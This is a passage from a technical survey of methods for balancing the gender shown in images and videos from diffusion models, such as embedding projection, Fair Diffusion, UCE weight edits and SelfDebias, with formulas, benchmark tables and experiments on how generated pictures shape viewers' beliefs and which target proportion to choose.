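Projecting out the prompts' embeddings can remove more than sex, because the prompts also share other content. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for sex and one for being a doctor, with "a male doctor" at (−1, 2), "a female doctor" at (1, 2) and "a doctor" at (−0.5, 2). Every point in the plane is a combination of the first two embeddings, so projecting both out turns "a doctor" into (0, 0), which removes the profession as well as the sex. Projecting out only their difference, (2, 0), leaves (0, 2). Lian, Hu and colleagues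 (2026) raise this objection to Debias-VL in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* and use differences instead, as concept algebra does for scores.

Chuang and colleagues were more concerned that a few prompts give only a rough estimate of the sex direction. They added a calibration step that uses pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", whose embeddings should become nearly the same once sex is gone. The calibrated matrix *P* minimizes

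$$\|P-P_0\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|P\,d_k\|^2 ,$$

where *n* is the number of pairs, *d_k* is the difference between the two embeddings in pair *k*, and λ sets how much the pairs count. The solution is *P*₀*C*, with

$$C = \Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k\,d_k^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix *C* acts as a soft projection. If there is only one pair, with difference *d*, *C* divides the component along *d* by 1 + λ‖*d*‖² and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged. In the example ‖*d*‖² is 4, so λ = 1 shrinks the sex component of "a doctor" from −0.5 to −0.1.

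For image generation, Chuang and colleagues dropped *P*₀ and used *C* alone, because they wanted to balance the sexes in the pictures rather than erase sex completely. They computed one matrix from 80 professions, with λ = 500, and applied it to 20 other professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, generating 100 images for each.

The edit had a much larger effect on the embeddings than on the pictures. For the 20 new professions, the average distance between the male and female embeddings fell by 70%, from 0.54 to 0.16. The imbalance in the pictures (Δ), measured using CLIP's labels, fell by only 14%, from 0.58 to 0.50. When people labelled a smaller set of 25 images per profession, Δ fell from 0.67 to 0.53.

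### A neutral embedding does not set a proportion

A photograph of a face usually shows a man or a woman, even if the prompt doesn't specify which. If an edit removes sex from the text embedding, the image network still usually generates one or the other, and the projection doesn't set how often it generates a woman.

A simple model shows how the skew can survive. Let *x* be the embedding's position along the sex direction, with higher values more female, and suppose that the network draws men with log-odds

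$$\log\frac{p_{\text{man}}}{p_{\text{woman}}} = a - b\,x .$$

The constant *a* stands for the effect of everything else in the prompt, including what the image network has learned about who does which job. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = 2 and *x* = −0.5, the network draws 92% men. Projection sets *x* to 0, which still gives 82% men. An even split would require *x* = 0.75, which is on the female side of neutral, and the required value would be different for another occupation or network.

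Lian and colleagues' tests of Debias-VL on Stable Diffusion 2.1 show that making the text embedding neutral does not necessarily balance the images. They generated 100 images for each of 34 occupations. With prompts that named no sex, the plain projection *P*₀ lowered Δ only from 0.68 to 0.56, so the images remained heavily skewed. They also used prompts that name a sex, such as "a photo of a male doctor", and had people check the five prompts whose images matched the text worst. The share of those images with the requested sex fell from 75% to 53%, close to chance, so the edit had removed nearly all of the user's control over sex for those prompts. Lian and colleagues propose keeping part of the sex component, which gave about the same Δ and left the share with the requested sex at 75%.

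*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats captioning and image generation differently. Projection suits captioning because a caption can say "a person" when someone's gender is unclear. In photographs where annotators were unsure of the person's gender, projection reduced the share of captions with gendered words from 36% to 20%. It also removed gendered words from captions for people whose gender was clear, so BioPro skips projection for images with a large gender component. With that rule, the share for the unclear photographs was 23%.

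An image generator has no equivalent of "a person". The BioPro team tested ten stereotyped occupations in two models, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell, with 100 images per occupation. Projection alone lowered the average share of the more common sex from 93.2% to 92.1% in the first model and from 98.5% to 97.1% in the second. They therefore added a term that pushes the embedding towards the rarer sex. For an occupation with too many women, the matrix minimizes

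$$\|P-P_\perp\|^2+\lambda_g\|PZ_f-Z_m\|^2 ,$$

where *P*⊥ is the projection and the columns of *Z_f* and *Z_m* are the embeddings of matching female and male prompts. The new term moves "a female nurse" towards "a male nurse". For occupations with too many men, a second matrix does the reverse. With this push, the share of the more common sex fell to 67.8% and 60.4%, and only 0.2% of the images for prompts that named a sex showed the wrong one.

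So nearly all of the improvement came from the push. To use it, someone must know in advance which sex is rarer for each occupation. Because λ_g sets the strength of the push, the user can reach a particular share only by trial and error.

Fu, Brown and colleagues' *FairImagen* (2025) did better in the same test, lowering the shares to 72.5% and 64.6%. It derives its projection from a small set of prompts labelled by demographic group. If the simple model above is roughly right, the result of any projection depends on where its neutral point lies relative to the network's point of balance.

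That point may lie well away from neutral. In *MoESD*, Wang and Specia (2024) raised λ in Debias-VL while keeping the prompt and seed fixed. The figures became more and more masculine, and some women turned into men. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* may explain why. It found that neutral prompts were closer to masculine prompts than to feminine ones in three versions of Stable Diffusion, both in the text embedding and during denoising. If these networks respond to an embedding without a clear sex much like a male one, erasing sex should help with nurses and do little for surgeons. In FLUX.1-dev, however, projection alone changed neither the male-stereotyped nor the female-stereotyped occupations by more than two percentage points.

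### Sex takes up more than one direction

At a given noisy image, changing a concept with two values moves the score along at most one direction. This follows from probability theory and doesn't carry over to text embeddings, where information about sex can be spread over many directions.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, measured this spread in CLIP's embeddings of face photographs, which have 512 numbers each. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and so on. A fresh classifier then tried to recover gender from the result:

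| Directions removed | Accuracy in predicting gender |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 5 | 67.7% |
| 10 | 59.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy in predicting race and age hardly changed, so the removed directions were fairly specific to gender.

The results for Debias-VL suggest that the direction from "male" to "female" in text embeddings also varies somewhat between professions. If the embeddings in all 80 training pairs had differed along the same direction, calibration with λ = 500 would have shrunk the average distance within a pair from 0.56 to less than 0.01, but it fell only to 0.14.

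After removing the directions, Zhao and colleagues put something back in their place. With the removed directions as the rows of *U*, the edited embedding is

$$x'' = (I-U^\top U)\,x + U^\top U\,\bar x ,$$

where *x̄* is the average embedding of examples whose gender a classifier was least sure about. This has the same form as concept algebra, with *x̄* as the reference. But *x̄* is one fixed vector, whereas the sex part of the score for "a person" changes with the noisy image.

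They removed five directions and tested the edit on Stable Diffusion XL and on CoDi, a model that generates several kinds of media. They generated ten images per prompt for each of 83 occupations, using both neutral prompts and prompts that named a gender.

| Model | Share of the more common sex, neutral prompts | Wrong sex, prompts naming a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 83.3% → 78.7% | 2.4% → 0.8% |
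| CoDi | 84.9% → 81.2% | 5.5% → 2.5% |

With only ten images, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 62% in the middle column. Measured from that baseline, the edit removed about a fifth of the skew in Stable Diffusion XL and a sixth in CoDi.

The last column is more surprising, because one would expect removing gender from the embedding to make the model worse at following a request for a man or a woman. After the edit, all embeddings have the same values along the five removed directions, so the requested gender must have reached the image network through other directions or through parts of the embedding that the edit left alone. Stereotypes about occupations could reach it the same way, which may be why the neutral prompts stayed so skewed.

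### From the embedding to the video

A better-targeted edit to the embedding can still change the mix considerably. In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this using Open-Sora, an open text-to-video model. For 16 occupations, they compared the CLIP embeddings of neutral prompts with those of male and female versions, and combined the differences into a single gender axis *g*. They measured each occupation's gender lean as the dot product of its neutral embedding with *g*.

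They then checked four of the occupations against 100 videos each, made from neutral prompts. The videos showed mostly men as chief executives and doctors, whose embeddings leaned male, and mostly women as nurses and teachers, whose embeddings leaned female. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all four occupations have well-known stereotypes and almost any measure that reflects stereotypes would have sorted them correctly.

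Their edit is a more direct test because it changes the embedding and leaves the video network unchanged. It places the new embedding on the arc between the male and female versions of the prompt, closer to the sex that the original embedding was farther from. Like BioPro's extra term, this pushes towards one sex instead of only removing information. Zhong and colleagues made 60 videos per occupation and reported how far the labels diverged from an even split. The table converts the divergences for human labels into approximate shares of the more common sex.

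| Occupation | Unedited | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100% | 78% |
| Doctor | 96% | 68% |
| Nurse | 99% | 71% |
| Teacher | 63% | 62% |

Only the embedding changed, so it must affect the mix. The results do not establish the paper's stronger claim that the text encoder is the main source of the bias, because shifting the embedding could also offset a preference that the video network had learned on its own. FairImagen's projection, which had worked fairly well on FLUX, left the chief executives all of one sex.

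Open-Sora uses a second text encoder, T5. When Zhong and colleagues applied the edit to T5 as well, the average divergence for chief executives and doctors rose from 0.025 to 0.122, on a scale where 0.216 means all the people generated are of one sex. They describe this as overcorrection. An edit tuned to one encoder may therefore fail on another, which matters for newer generators that use several.

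The method restores the original embedding after at least half of the steps. This improved video quality but had no consistent effect on the balance of men and women. The divergence rose from 0.016 to 0.025 for the two male-dominated occupations and fell from 0.025 to 0.018 for the other two. These results fit the evidence from still images that a figure's sex is determined early in generation.

### Comparison with editing the score

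The table puts the results for still images on the common scale of Δ.

| Edit to the embedding | Tested by | Model | Δ before | Δ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debias-VL, projection | Lian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Debias-VL, calibrated | Lian and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Debias-VL, calibrated | Wang and Specia | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
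| Debias-VL, calibrated | Wang and Specia | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Five directions replaced | Zhao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| FairImagen | Lin and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| BioPro, projection only | Lin and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| BioPro, with the push | Lin and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Wang and Specia used 153 occupations and chose the best λ separately for each model, so a poor λ taken from elsewhere doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed no change. These tests differ in their occupations and classifiers, and they don't include concept algebra. Gandikota and colleagues did include it in their comparison, where it performed somewhat better than Debias-VL.

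Editing the embedding takes far less compute than editing the score, because it needs one matrix multiplication before generation begins and no extra runs of the image network. It also works on generators where editing the score is difficult or impossible. For example, FLUX.1-schnell is distilled to finish a picture in a few steps, and BioPro changed its output more than it changed FLUX.1-dev's.

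Editing the text embedding along a fixed direction makes the same change whatever image is forming, even if the early steps have produced an outline that looks like a man. The edit does not need to track the face's position, because the network determines where to apply the prompt. Wang and colleagues recompute their direction at each step and take the proportion of men and women from a reference prompt, whose images one can count beforehand. A plain projection of the embedding has no such reference, so the only way to learn what proportion it will produce is to generate images with it.

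Both approaches have side effects. Concept algebra disturbed the background in Park and colleagues' tests. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the plain projection lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, from 32.8 to 19.7. A large loss isn't inevitable, since BioPro lowered the score only from 0.291 to 0.288 (on a different scale) in FLUX.1-dev. Debias-VL's matrix is meant for every prompt, including those that ask for a man or a woman, so losing control over sex is more serious than it would be for an edit used only on neutral prompts.

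These tests include no reports of androgynous figures, but most could hardly have detected any. Several used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to label the person as male or female. The video labels included "unknown", but Zhong and colleagues left videos with that label out of the count.

Projecting sex out of the text embedding may produce fewer androgynous figures than averaging a male and a female score, which keeps pulling the figure back toward a mix of the two sexes. When the network receives an embedding halfway between "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", it computes a new score from that embedding and the current noisy image, so the figure can become clearly male or female as its outline forms, much as it does for "a person".

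In-between results are still possible. When Lin and colleagues used pairs of light and dark scenes instead of men and women, raising λ_g gradually darkened the skies. The masculine features in Wang and Specia's series of portraits also grew stronger gradually, so some settings may well produce faces that are hard to classify.

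## Methods that set the proportion of men and women directly

Projecting sex out of the text embedding leaves the proportion of men and women to the image network, and concept algebra takes it from a reference prompt. Other methods aim for a specified proportion. *EquiSteer* (2026) describes their shared task as generating men and women in that proportion when a prompt leaves sex open, while prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" work as before. These methods can choose a sex for each picture, alter the network until a count of its pictures matches the target, or steer a whole batch of pictures together.

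### Drawing a sex for each picture

The simplest way to choose a sex for each picture is to write it into the prompt. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user specifies a target distribution, and a language model turns "a doctor" into a matching set of prompts that each name a group. But a new prompt can change the whole picture. Fair Diffusion, by Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, keeps the prompt and adds a push towards one sex:

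1. A lookup table recognizes an occupation such as "firefighter" in the prompt and supplies instructions for it.
2. The program draws a sex at random, with probabilities that the user has set.
3. At each step, the network predicts the noise for "female person" and "male person" as well as for the prompt and the empty prompt.
4. If the draw was female, the program adds a term that points towards "female person" and away from "male person". If it was male, the term points the other way.

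If both instructions have strength *s* and we ignore the threshold that keeps only their strongest entries, the term for a woman is *s*(ε_female − ε_male). This is essentially the sex direction of concept algebra. But like negative prompting, it shifts the sex part of the score instead of replacing it, so the result still depends on how strongly the original prompt favours one sex.

Friedrich and colleagues tested an even draw between men and women on about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 250 images for each. They divided the occupations by which sex was more common in the training images, and in both groups the median share of women was between 46% and 54%. Individual occupations varied more. "Dishwasher" was difficult because the word also means a machine. In the sample pictures, made with the same seeds as the originals, the person changed while the composition stayed much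 the same. A user who wants 70% men only has to change the probability of the draw.

In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) got a much worse result for Fair Diffusion. On six professions in the same model, their measure of imbalance, which is 0 for an even split, rose from 0.73 to 0.79. An even draw can produce an uneven set if the steering often fails. If every draw for a man yields a man but only a fraction *r* of the draws for a woman yield a woman, the share of women is *r*/2, so a success rate of 40% gives 20% women. Friedrich and colleagues used fairly weak steering to avoid altering the pictures too much, which may be why the method failed in Kim, Kim and Baik's test.

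The recent method of Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, also draws a sex for each picture but applies it to the text embedding. For each attribute *A*, they embed prompts for ten professions with and without the attribute and average the differences:

$$v_A = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big[E(\text{profession}_k \text{ with } A) - E(\text{profession}_k)\big].$$

A table stores 14 of these vectors, for two sexes, four racial groups and their eight combinations. Before generating each picture, the program picks a vector at random according to the desired proportions and adds α times that vector to the prompt's embedding. Averaging over several professions matters because with a male vector taken from "mechanic" alone, 96% of the carpenters were still men.

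The strength α needed varies by occupation. In FLUX.1-dev, carpenters became women at about α = 0.75, while nurses became men only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures stopped looking like the requested occupation. For their main test, Sambandham and Schön fixed α at 1.25 and made 100 images for each of four professions not used to build the vectors. The table shows the approximate share of the more common sex, calculated from the label entropy they reported. The last column is their average concept coherence score, the probability that three question-answering models give to "yes" when asked whether the person is, say, a mechanic.

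| Method, on FLUX.1-dev | Firefighter | Mechanic | Flight attendant | Nurse | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Debias-VL | 70% | 72% | 81% | 100% | 0.58 |
| Concept algebra | 60% | 67% | 96% | 83% | 0.58 |
| Embedding Arithmetic, sex only | 50% | 50% | 56% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Embedding Arithmetic, sex and race | 56% | 56% | 56% | 82% | 0.60 |

Embedding Arithmetic came closest to an even split for all four professions when it changed only sex. When the vectors also specified race, the nurses remained 82% one sex. If half the draws were for men and every draw for a woman produced a woman, only about 36% of the draws for men produced a man. That fits the finding that nurses need an α above 1.25.

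The test also shows that concept algebra works on a flow-matching model, as expected from the formulas for velocity. It made the mix of men and women more even for three professions and slightly less even for flight attendants. Sambandham and Schön don't name the reference prompt they used for concept algebra, so a skewed reference could have contributed to the flight attendant result. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, concept algebra instead did better than Embedding Arithmetic for flight attendants. It brought the larger group down to about 82%, while Embedding Arithmetic, changing only sex, brought it down to 92%. But concept algebra also lowered the average coherence on that model from 0.65 to 0.55, while Embedding Arithmetic left it at 0.64.

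The coherence score only measures whether the occupation is recognizable. An image could score just as well if the mechanic looked ten years younger or the garage were different.

Pictures of several people are harder, because one vector applies to the whole image. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows an example in which Embedding Arithmetic gives all four nurses in a group the same demographic. A large set of such pictures could contain equal numbers of men and women without a single mixed group. The paper's method steers each person's region of the image separately, but takes 12.3 to 16.8 seconds per picture, compared with 7.9 for Embedding Arithmetic and 7.8 for the unedited model.

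### Changing the network until the count is right

One can change the network's weights once instead of steering every picture. The prompt reaches the image network through cross-attention layers, which multiply each word's embedding by two matrices. One product, the key, helps determine which parts of the picture the word affects, and the other, the value, is what the word contributes there. TIME, the forerunner of UCE, changes these matrices, which hold 2.2% of the weights of Stable Diffusion's image network (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023, *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

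TIME takes a source prompt such as "a CEO" and a destination prompt such as "a female CEO". Let *c* be the embedding of "CEO" in the source and *c*\* its embedding in the destination, where the word "female" has influenced it. For each matrix *W*, TIME finds the new matrix *W*′ that minimizes

$$\|W'c - Wc^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W'-W\|^2 .$$

The first term makes "CEO" alone act as it does in "a female CEO", and the second keeps the change small. For a single word, the solution is

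$$W' = W + \frac{(Wc^*-Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}.$$

The formula is longer for several words, but the program still computes the answer directly, in about 0.4 seconds. A small λ makes "CEO" act almost exactly as it does in "a female CEO", while a large λ barely changes the word's effect. Orgad and colleagues search for a value in between at which half the pictures for "A photo of a CEO" show women, and repeat the search for each profession.

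In pictures from other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing", the share of women rose from 4% to 35% for CEOs and from 2% to 50% for farmers. For teachers it fell from 85% to 35%, overshooting the target, so an edit strength that balances one wording may not balance another. The edited network still responds to the rest of the prompt. After the edit to "physician", the prompt "a pregnant doctor" produced only women, whereas Fair Diffusion with an even draw would push half of those pictures towards men unless the lookup table excluded the prompt.

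A more serious problem is that editing one occupation affects others. If *c*′ is the embedding of another word, the formula shows that its output changes by

$$(Wc^*-Wc)\,\frac{c\cdot c'}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}.$$

The change is large when the two embeddings point in similar directions. Raising the share of women in images of software developers also raised it in images of CEOs. When Orgad and colleagues edited all 35 professions together with one λ, the share of women among teachers dropped to 25%.

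UCE, by Gandikota and colleagues, addresses this interference with a list of concepts to protect. If *E* is the list of occupations to edit and *P* the protected list, it minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in E}\|W'c_i - v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2 .$$

This too has a direct solution. The target *v_i* is *W*(*c_i* + α_f *a_f* + α_m *a_m*), where *a_f* and *a_m* are the embeddings of "female" and "male" and the two α's are adjustable amounts. The program finds these amounts by trial and error:

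1. It generates trial pictures for each occupation on the edit list, and CLIP counts the men and women.
2. If the share for an occupation is within 5 percentage points of the target, the program moves that occupation to the protected list.
3. For the other occupations, it adjusts the α's in favour of the rarer sex, by an amount proportional to the remaining gap.
4. It solves for new weights and starts again, until the edit list is empty.

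A share within 5 points of an even split means a Δ below 0.10, yet the finished model averaged 0.22 in the paper's evaluation. Counselors, for example, began with a split of 53 to 47, already within the tolerance, and ended at 70 to 30. Either the protection was too weak, since the formula penalizes changes to protected concepts but doesn't prevent them, or the trial pictures differed from those in the final test. Chance can also stop the loop too early. If an occupation still produces 70% men, ten trial pictures will show exactly five men about one time in ten, and repeated checks make an early stop more likely.

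UCE may also be sensitive to wording. Kim and colleagues found slightly more imbalance with UCE than without it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.90 compared with 0.85). Their prompts ended in "a person", as did those of Shen and colleagues, who also got poor results with UCE. UCE changes how the network processes the names of occupations, so the extra noun may bring back associations that the edit did not change. Neither group tested this explanation. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that changing the guidance scale can also undo a correction. The trial pictures should therefore be made with the same prompts and settings that later users will use.

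### Steering a whole batch

Fair Diffusion and UCE both need someone to name the attribute. Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, leave this to a clustering program. Their method, SelfDebias, works as follows:

1. The program generates 2,000 pictures of people. It saves the activity of the network's bottleneck during generation and the CLIP embedding of each finished picture.
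2. It trains a small network to predict the finished picture's embedding from the bottleneck activity. This step is necessary because the raw activity does not fall into clear groups by sex.
3. It sorts the predicted embeddings into clusters. With two clusters, pictures of faces divide roughly into men and women, although the program has no labels.
4. When it generates a new batch, it estimates at each step how the pictures are distributed over the clusters and adjusts the bottleneck activity to bring that distribution closer to the target.

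Let *z_i* be the predicted embedding of picture *i* and *c_j* the centre of cluster *j*. The program gives the picture a share in each cluster and averages the shares over the *N* pictures in the batch:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{8\cos(z_i,\,c_j)}}{\sum_k e^{8\cos(z_i,\,c_k)}}, \qquad P_j = \frac1N\sum_i p_{ij}.$$

It then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *P* and the target *U*, Σⱼ *P_j* log(*P_j*/*U_j*), which is zero when the two are equal. By default, clusters at the same level have equal targets.

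On faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the measured discrepancy fell from 0.317 to 0.009. If Vardhana and colleagues calculated it over two classes, as their formula suggests, the split went from about 72–28 to 51–49. The gain in their sample grid is smaller, from 22% men to 44%. Clusters learned from "a photo of a person" also worked for occupations, with a Δ of 0.18 for doctors and 0.04 for teachers. Adding finer clusters to cover race and age as well worsened the FID from 70.5 to 87.1.

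The method can also aim for unequal clusters, and one example steers pictures towards 70% men. This requires someone to look at the clusters and identify the one containing men. Working without labels helps most when nobody knows beforehand what the imbalance will be. For "a peaceful moment", the clusters separated scenes with people from scenes without them, and the number without people fell from 20 to 16 out of 32.

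Because *P* is an average over the batch, androgynous figures can meet an even target as well as an equal mix of men and women can. *P* is (½, ½) when half the pictures belong entirely to each cluster, and also when every figure lies midway between the clusters. If the target is even and the batch contains one picture, only a figure at the midpoint meets the target. Vardhana and colleagues do not report whether any of their figures were androgynous.

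The method pushes some pictures harder than others, which helps explain which ones change. With two clusters and an even target, the push on a picture's log-odds is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the picture's share in the women's cluster. If a picture's embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the women's centre and 0.6 with the men's, *p* is 0.92 and the product is 0.08. For an ambiguous picture, with *p* at 0.5, the product is 0.25, about three times as much. Vardhana and colleagues also observe that the method mainly moves pictures near the boundary between clusters.

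Giving each picture its own target avoids the problem with the average. d'Audiffret and colleagues set target proportions for a batch, assign each picture a value of the attribute and guide it towards that value. Kim and colleagues' method, Text Embedding Steering, first makes a rough preview from each seed. CLIP ranks the previews from most male to most female, and the program assigns half the seeds to each sex, so seeds tend to keep the sex they already lean towards. The method then adjusts the text embedding repeatedly during generation. It reduced the imbalance on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.73 to 0.09, but on Stable Diffusion 2.1 each picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2.

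Fixed quotas also remove chance variation in the mix, so a user who asks for four pictures gets two men and two women. If the sex of each person were instead drawn independently with even odds, all four would be the same sex one time in eight, even if the steering never failed.

### Compared with a subspace edit

The table sets these methods beside concept algebra with "a person" as the reference.

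| Method | What sets the proportion | Can one seed give either sex? | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra | The reference prompt | No | Five network runs per step instead of two |
| Fair Diffusion | The probability of the draw | Yes | Four runs per step instead of two |
| Embedding Arithmetic | The probability of the draw | Yes | Almost none |
| UCE | The target chosen when editing the weights | No | Trial pictures once, then none |
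| SelfDebias | The target for the clusters | Yes, depending on the rest of the batch | 3.6 hours once, then 1.9 times as long per picture |

The entries for seeds assume that the sampler's settings stay the same. After a UCE edit, or under concept algebra with a neutral reference, a seed that produces a male nurse will produce the same one every time. With Fair Diffusion, the same seed can produce a man for one user and a woman for another. With SelfDebias, the result might also switch between a man and a woman if the other pictures in the batch change, which makes a single picture harder to reproduce.

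Concept algebra could also pick "a man" or "a woman" at random as the reference, in proportions set by the user. Each seed could then give either sex, and the number of runs per step would fall to four. Park and colleagues got a nearly even split with explicit references, which suggests that this would work, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Users can also specify the proportion with SuperDiff's OR rule.

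Comparing how much else changes in the picture is harder. Kim and colleagues measured how closely edited pictures resembled the originals from the same seeds, on a scale where 100 means identical embeddings. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE scored 82.7 and Fair Diffusion scored 75.9. But UCE did not reduce the imbalance in that test, and a method that changed nothing would score 100. A fair comparison would use only pictures in which the person's sex had changed, and would measure the background separately from the person.

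None of the numerical targets accounts for the differences in pose and activity that Chakraborty and colleagues call depiction bias. UCE's loop, for example, would stop once 50% of the generated firefighters were women, whether those women were fighting a fire or smiling in front of a truck.

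## What proportion the images should show, and who chooses it

Most of the tests described so far treat an even split as the goal. But a program that can show women in 50% of its images can also show them in 22% or 90%, so someone has to choose the proportion. How much that choice matters depends on how skewed the images are now and whether they affect the people who see them.

### How skewed current generators are

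Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five wordings that name no gender. A classifier labelled 76.4% of the figures as men. Even in the ten occupations that people traditionally associate with women, such as librarian and social worker, 57.6% were labelled as men. Luccioni and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 across about 150 occupations.

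Newer versions of Stable Diffusion changed the overall share of men more than the balance within each occupation. The overall share was 77% in version 1.5, 81% in XL and 70% in 3 Medium. But the average occupation was 29 percentage points away from an even split in both the oldest and the newest version, a Δ of 0.58. Between XL and 3 Medium, the share of men in the traditionally female occupations fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. The totals imply that in the other ten occupations it fell only from about 96.5% to 95%. The increase in women from XL to 3 Medium was therefore mainly in the traditionally female occupations.

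*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found a sharper division between occupations. Men appeared in 93% of the images for male-stereotyped professions, 22.5% for female-stereotyped ones and 68.3% for professions without a stereotype. The overall share of men ranged from 46.7% to 73.3% across the models. The best model weakened occupational stereotypes instead of exaggerating them, so at least some developers can avoid a strong skew.

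A generator can also show few women because it draws the stereotypical worker for each job. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt named only the occupation. Women make up 47.1% of employed Americans. Official figures exist for eight of the 11 occupations, and women are the majority in seven of those eight.

### How the pictures affect viewers

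AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) report a preregistered experiment in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. They showed Americans six generated portraits of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors, either all men or three men and three women. Participants then estimated the percentage of men in that job in the United States. Compared with people who saw no portraits, those who saw only men gave higher estimates and those who saw the mixed set gave lower ones. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference. The researchers count a lower estimate as less biased, but it is more accurate only if it is closer to the real share of men in the job.

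In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) tested associations instead of estimates. Across three studies, 1,881 people used a simulated image generator whose output the researchers controlled, then took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked brilliance with men. Stereotypical pictures did not strengthen this link compared with pictures of neutral objects such as DVDs, but counter-stereotypical pictures weakened it.

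The two results are compatible. Six pictures can change a guess about numbers, but people who had seen only objects already linked men with brilliance fairly strongly, so a few more stereotypical pictures may have added little.

Research on image search suggests that such effects can outlast the session. *Online images amplify gender bias* reports an experiment in which people who googled pictures of occupations afterwards had stronger gender associations than people who googled descriptions. According to Stanford University (2024), some of the bias remained three days later. The pictures came from the web, so the result applies to generated images only by analogy.

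Pictures can also change beliefs about age. Walsh, writing for UC Berkeley, describes an experiment in which about 500 people either labelled the gender of workers in Google images or looked at unrelated pictures. Those who had seen women in an occupation estimated a lower average age for it, and those who had seen men estimated a higher one. Since image generators usually draw women younger than men in the same job, adding women to a set of portraits could correct a false impression about gender but create one about age.

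Generated faces can affect how people judge real job candidates. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 Americans to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Participants who had also seen profiles with attractive AI-generated faces would have interviewed 72.5% of the same set of real candidates, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen only ordinary photographs. The experiment used unusually attractive generated faces and did not vary the proportion of women.

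### Three possible targets

The table shows how far the possible targets differ for computer programmers, and compares them with what the four versions of Stable Diffusion drew. One target is 22%, the share of programmers who were women in 2023 according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, where Gupta and Brown get their workforce figures. The last column shows how often a user who asks for four separate pictures would get no women.

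| Source of the proportion | Women per 100 portraits | Chance of no women in four |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion, four versions | 0 to 3 | 89 to 100% |
| US workforce, 2023 | 22 | 37% |
| "A person" in GPT Image 1.5 | 36 | 17% |
| Even split | 50 | 6% |
| "A person" in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99 | Almost 0% |

Meeting any of these targets would require drawing more women than Stable Diffusion does, but how many more depends on the target. For nurses, 87% of whom are women in the same statistics, the direction of the correction could also depend on the target. If a model draws only women as nurses, matching either the workforce share or an even split requires more men. If 70% of the nurses it draws are women, matching the workforce share requires more women, while an even split requires fewer.

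One argument for an even split is that a prompt such as "a programmer" does not specify sex, so a model that favours one sex adds something the user did not ask for. An even split also needs no statistics, and it works for prompts that name no occupation, such as "a genius" or "a neighbour". The experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues and by Sim and colleagues also give some support to an even split, since pictures that depart from a stereotype can weaken it.

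The main objection to an even split is that it misinforms. Someone who sees as many female as male programmers may conclude that the profession has no shortage of women. An even split can also make women less visible in fields where they are the majority, for example by cutting their share of nurses from 87% to 50%. Nor does it correct bias in how men and women are depicted. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the difference in posture between generated men and women is largest in occupations where women are rare, which are also the occupations where an even split adds the most women.

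Matching the workforce avoids the charge of misinformation, and it is close to what people say they want. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (2026), Richter, Krügel and Uhl asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in six groups, including chief executives, firefighters and nurses. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one group, with zero to ten women, and judged which mix was appropriate. The answers were close to the participants' own estimates. Only 5% chose an exactly even split for a group they believed to be uneven, and 12% wanted the real majority to be the minority in the picture. But for chief executives, answers were on average about 14 points closer to an even split than estimates.

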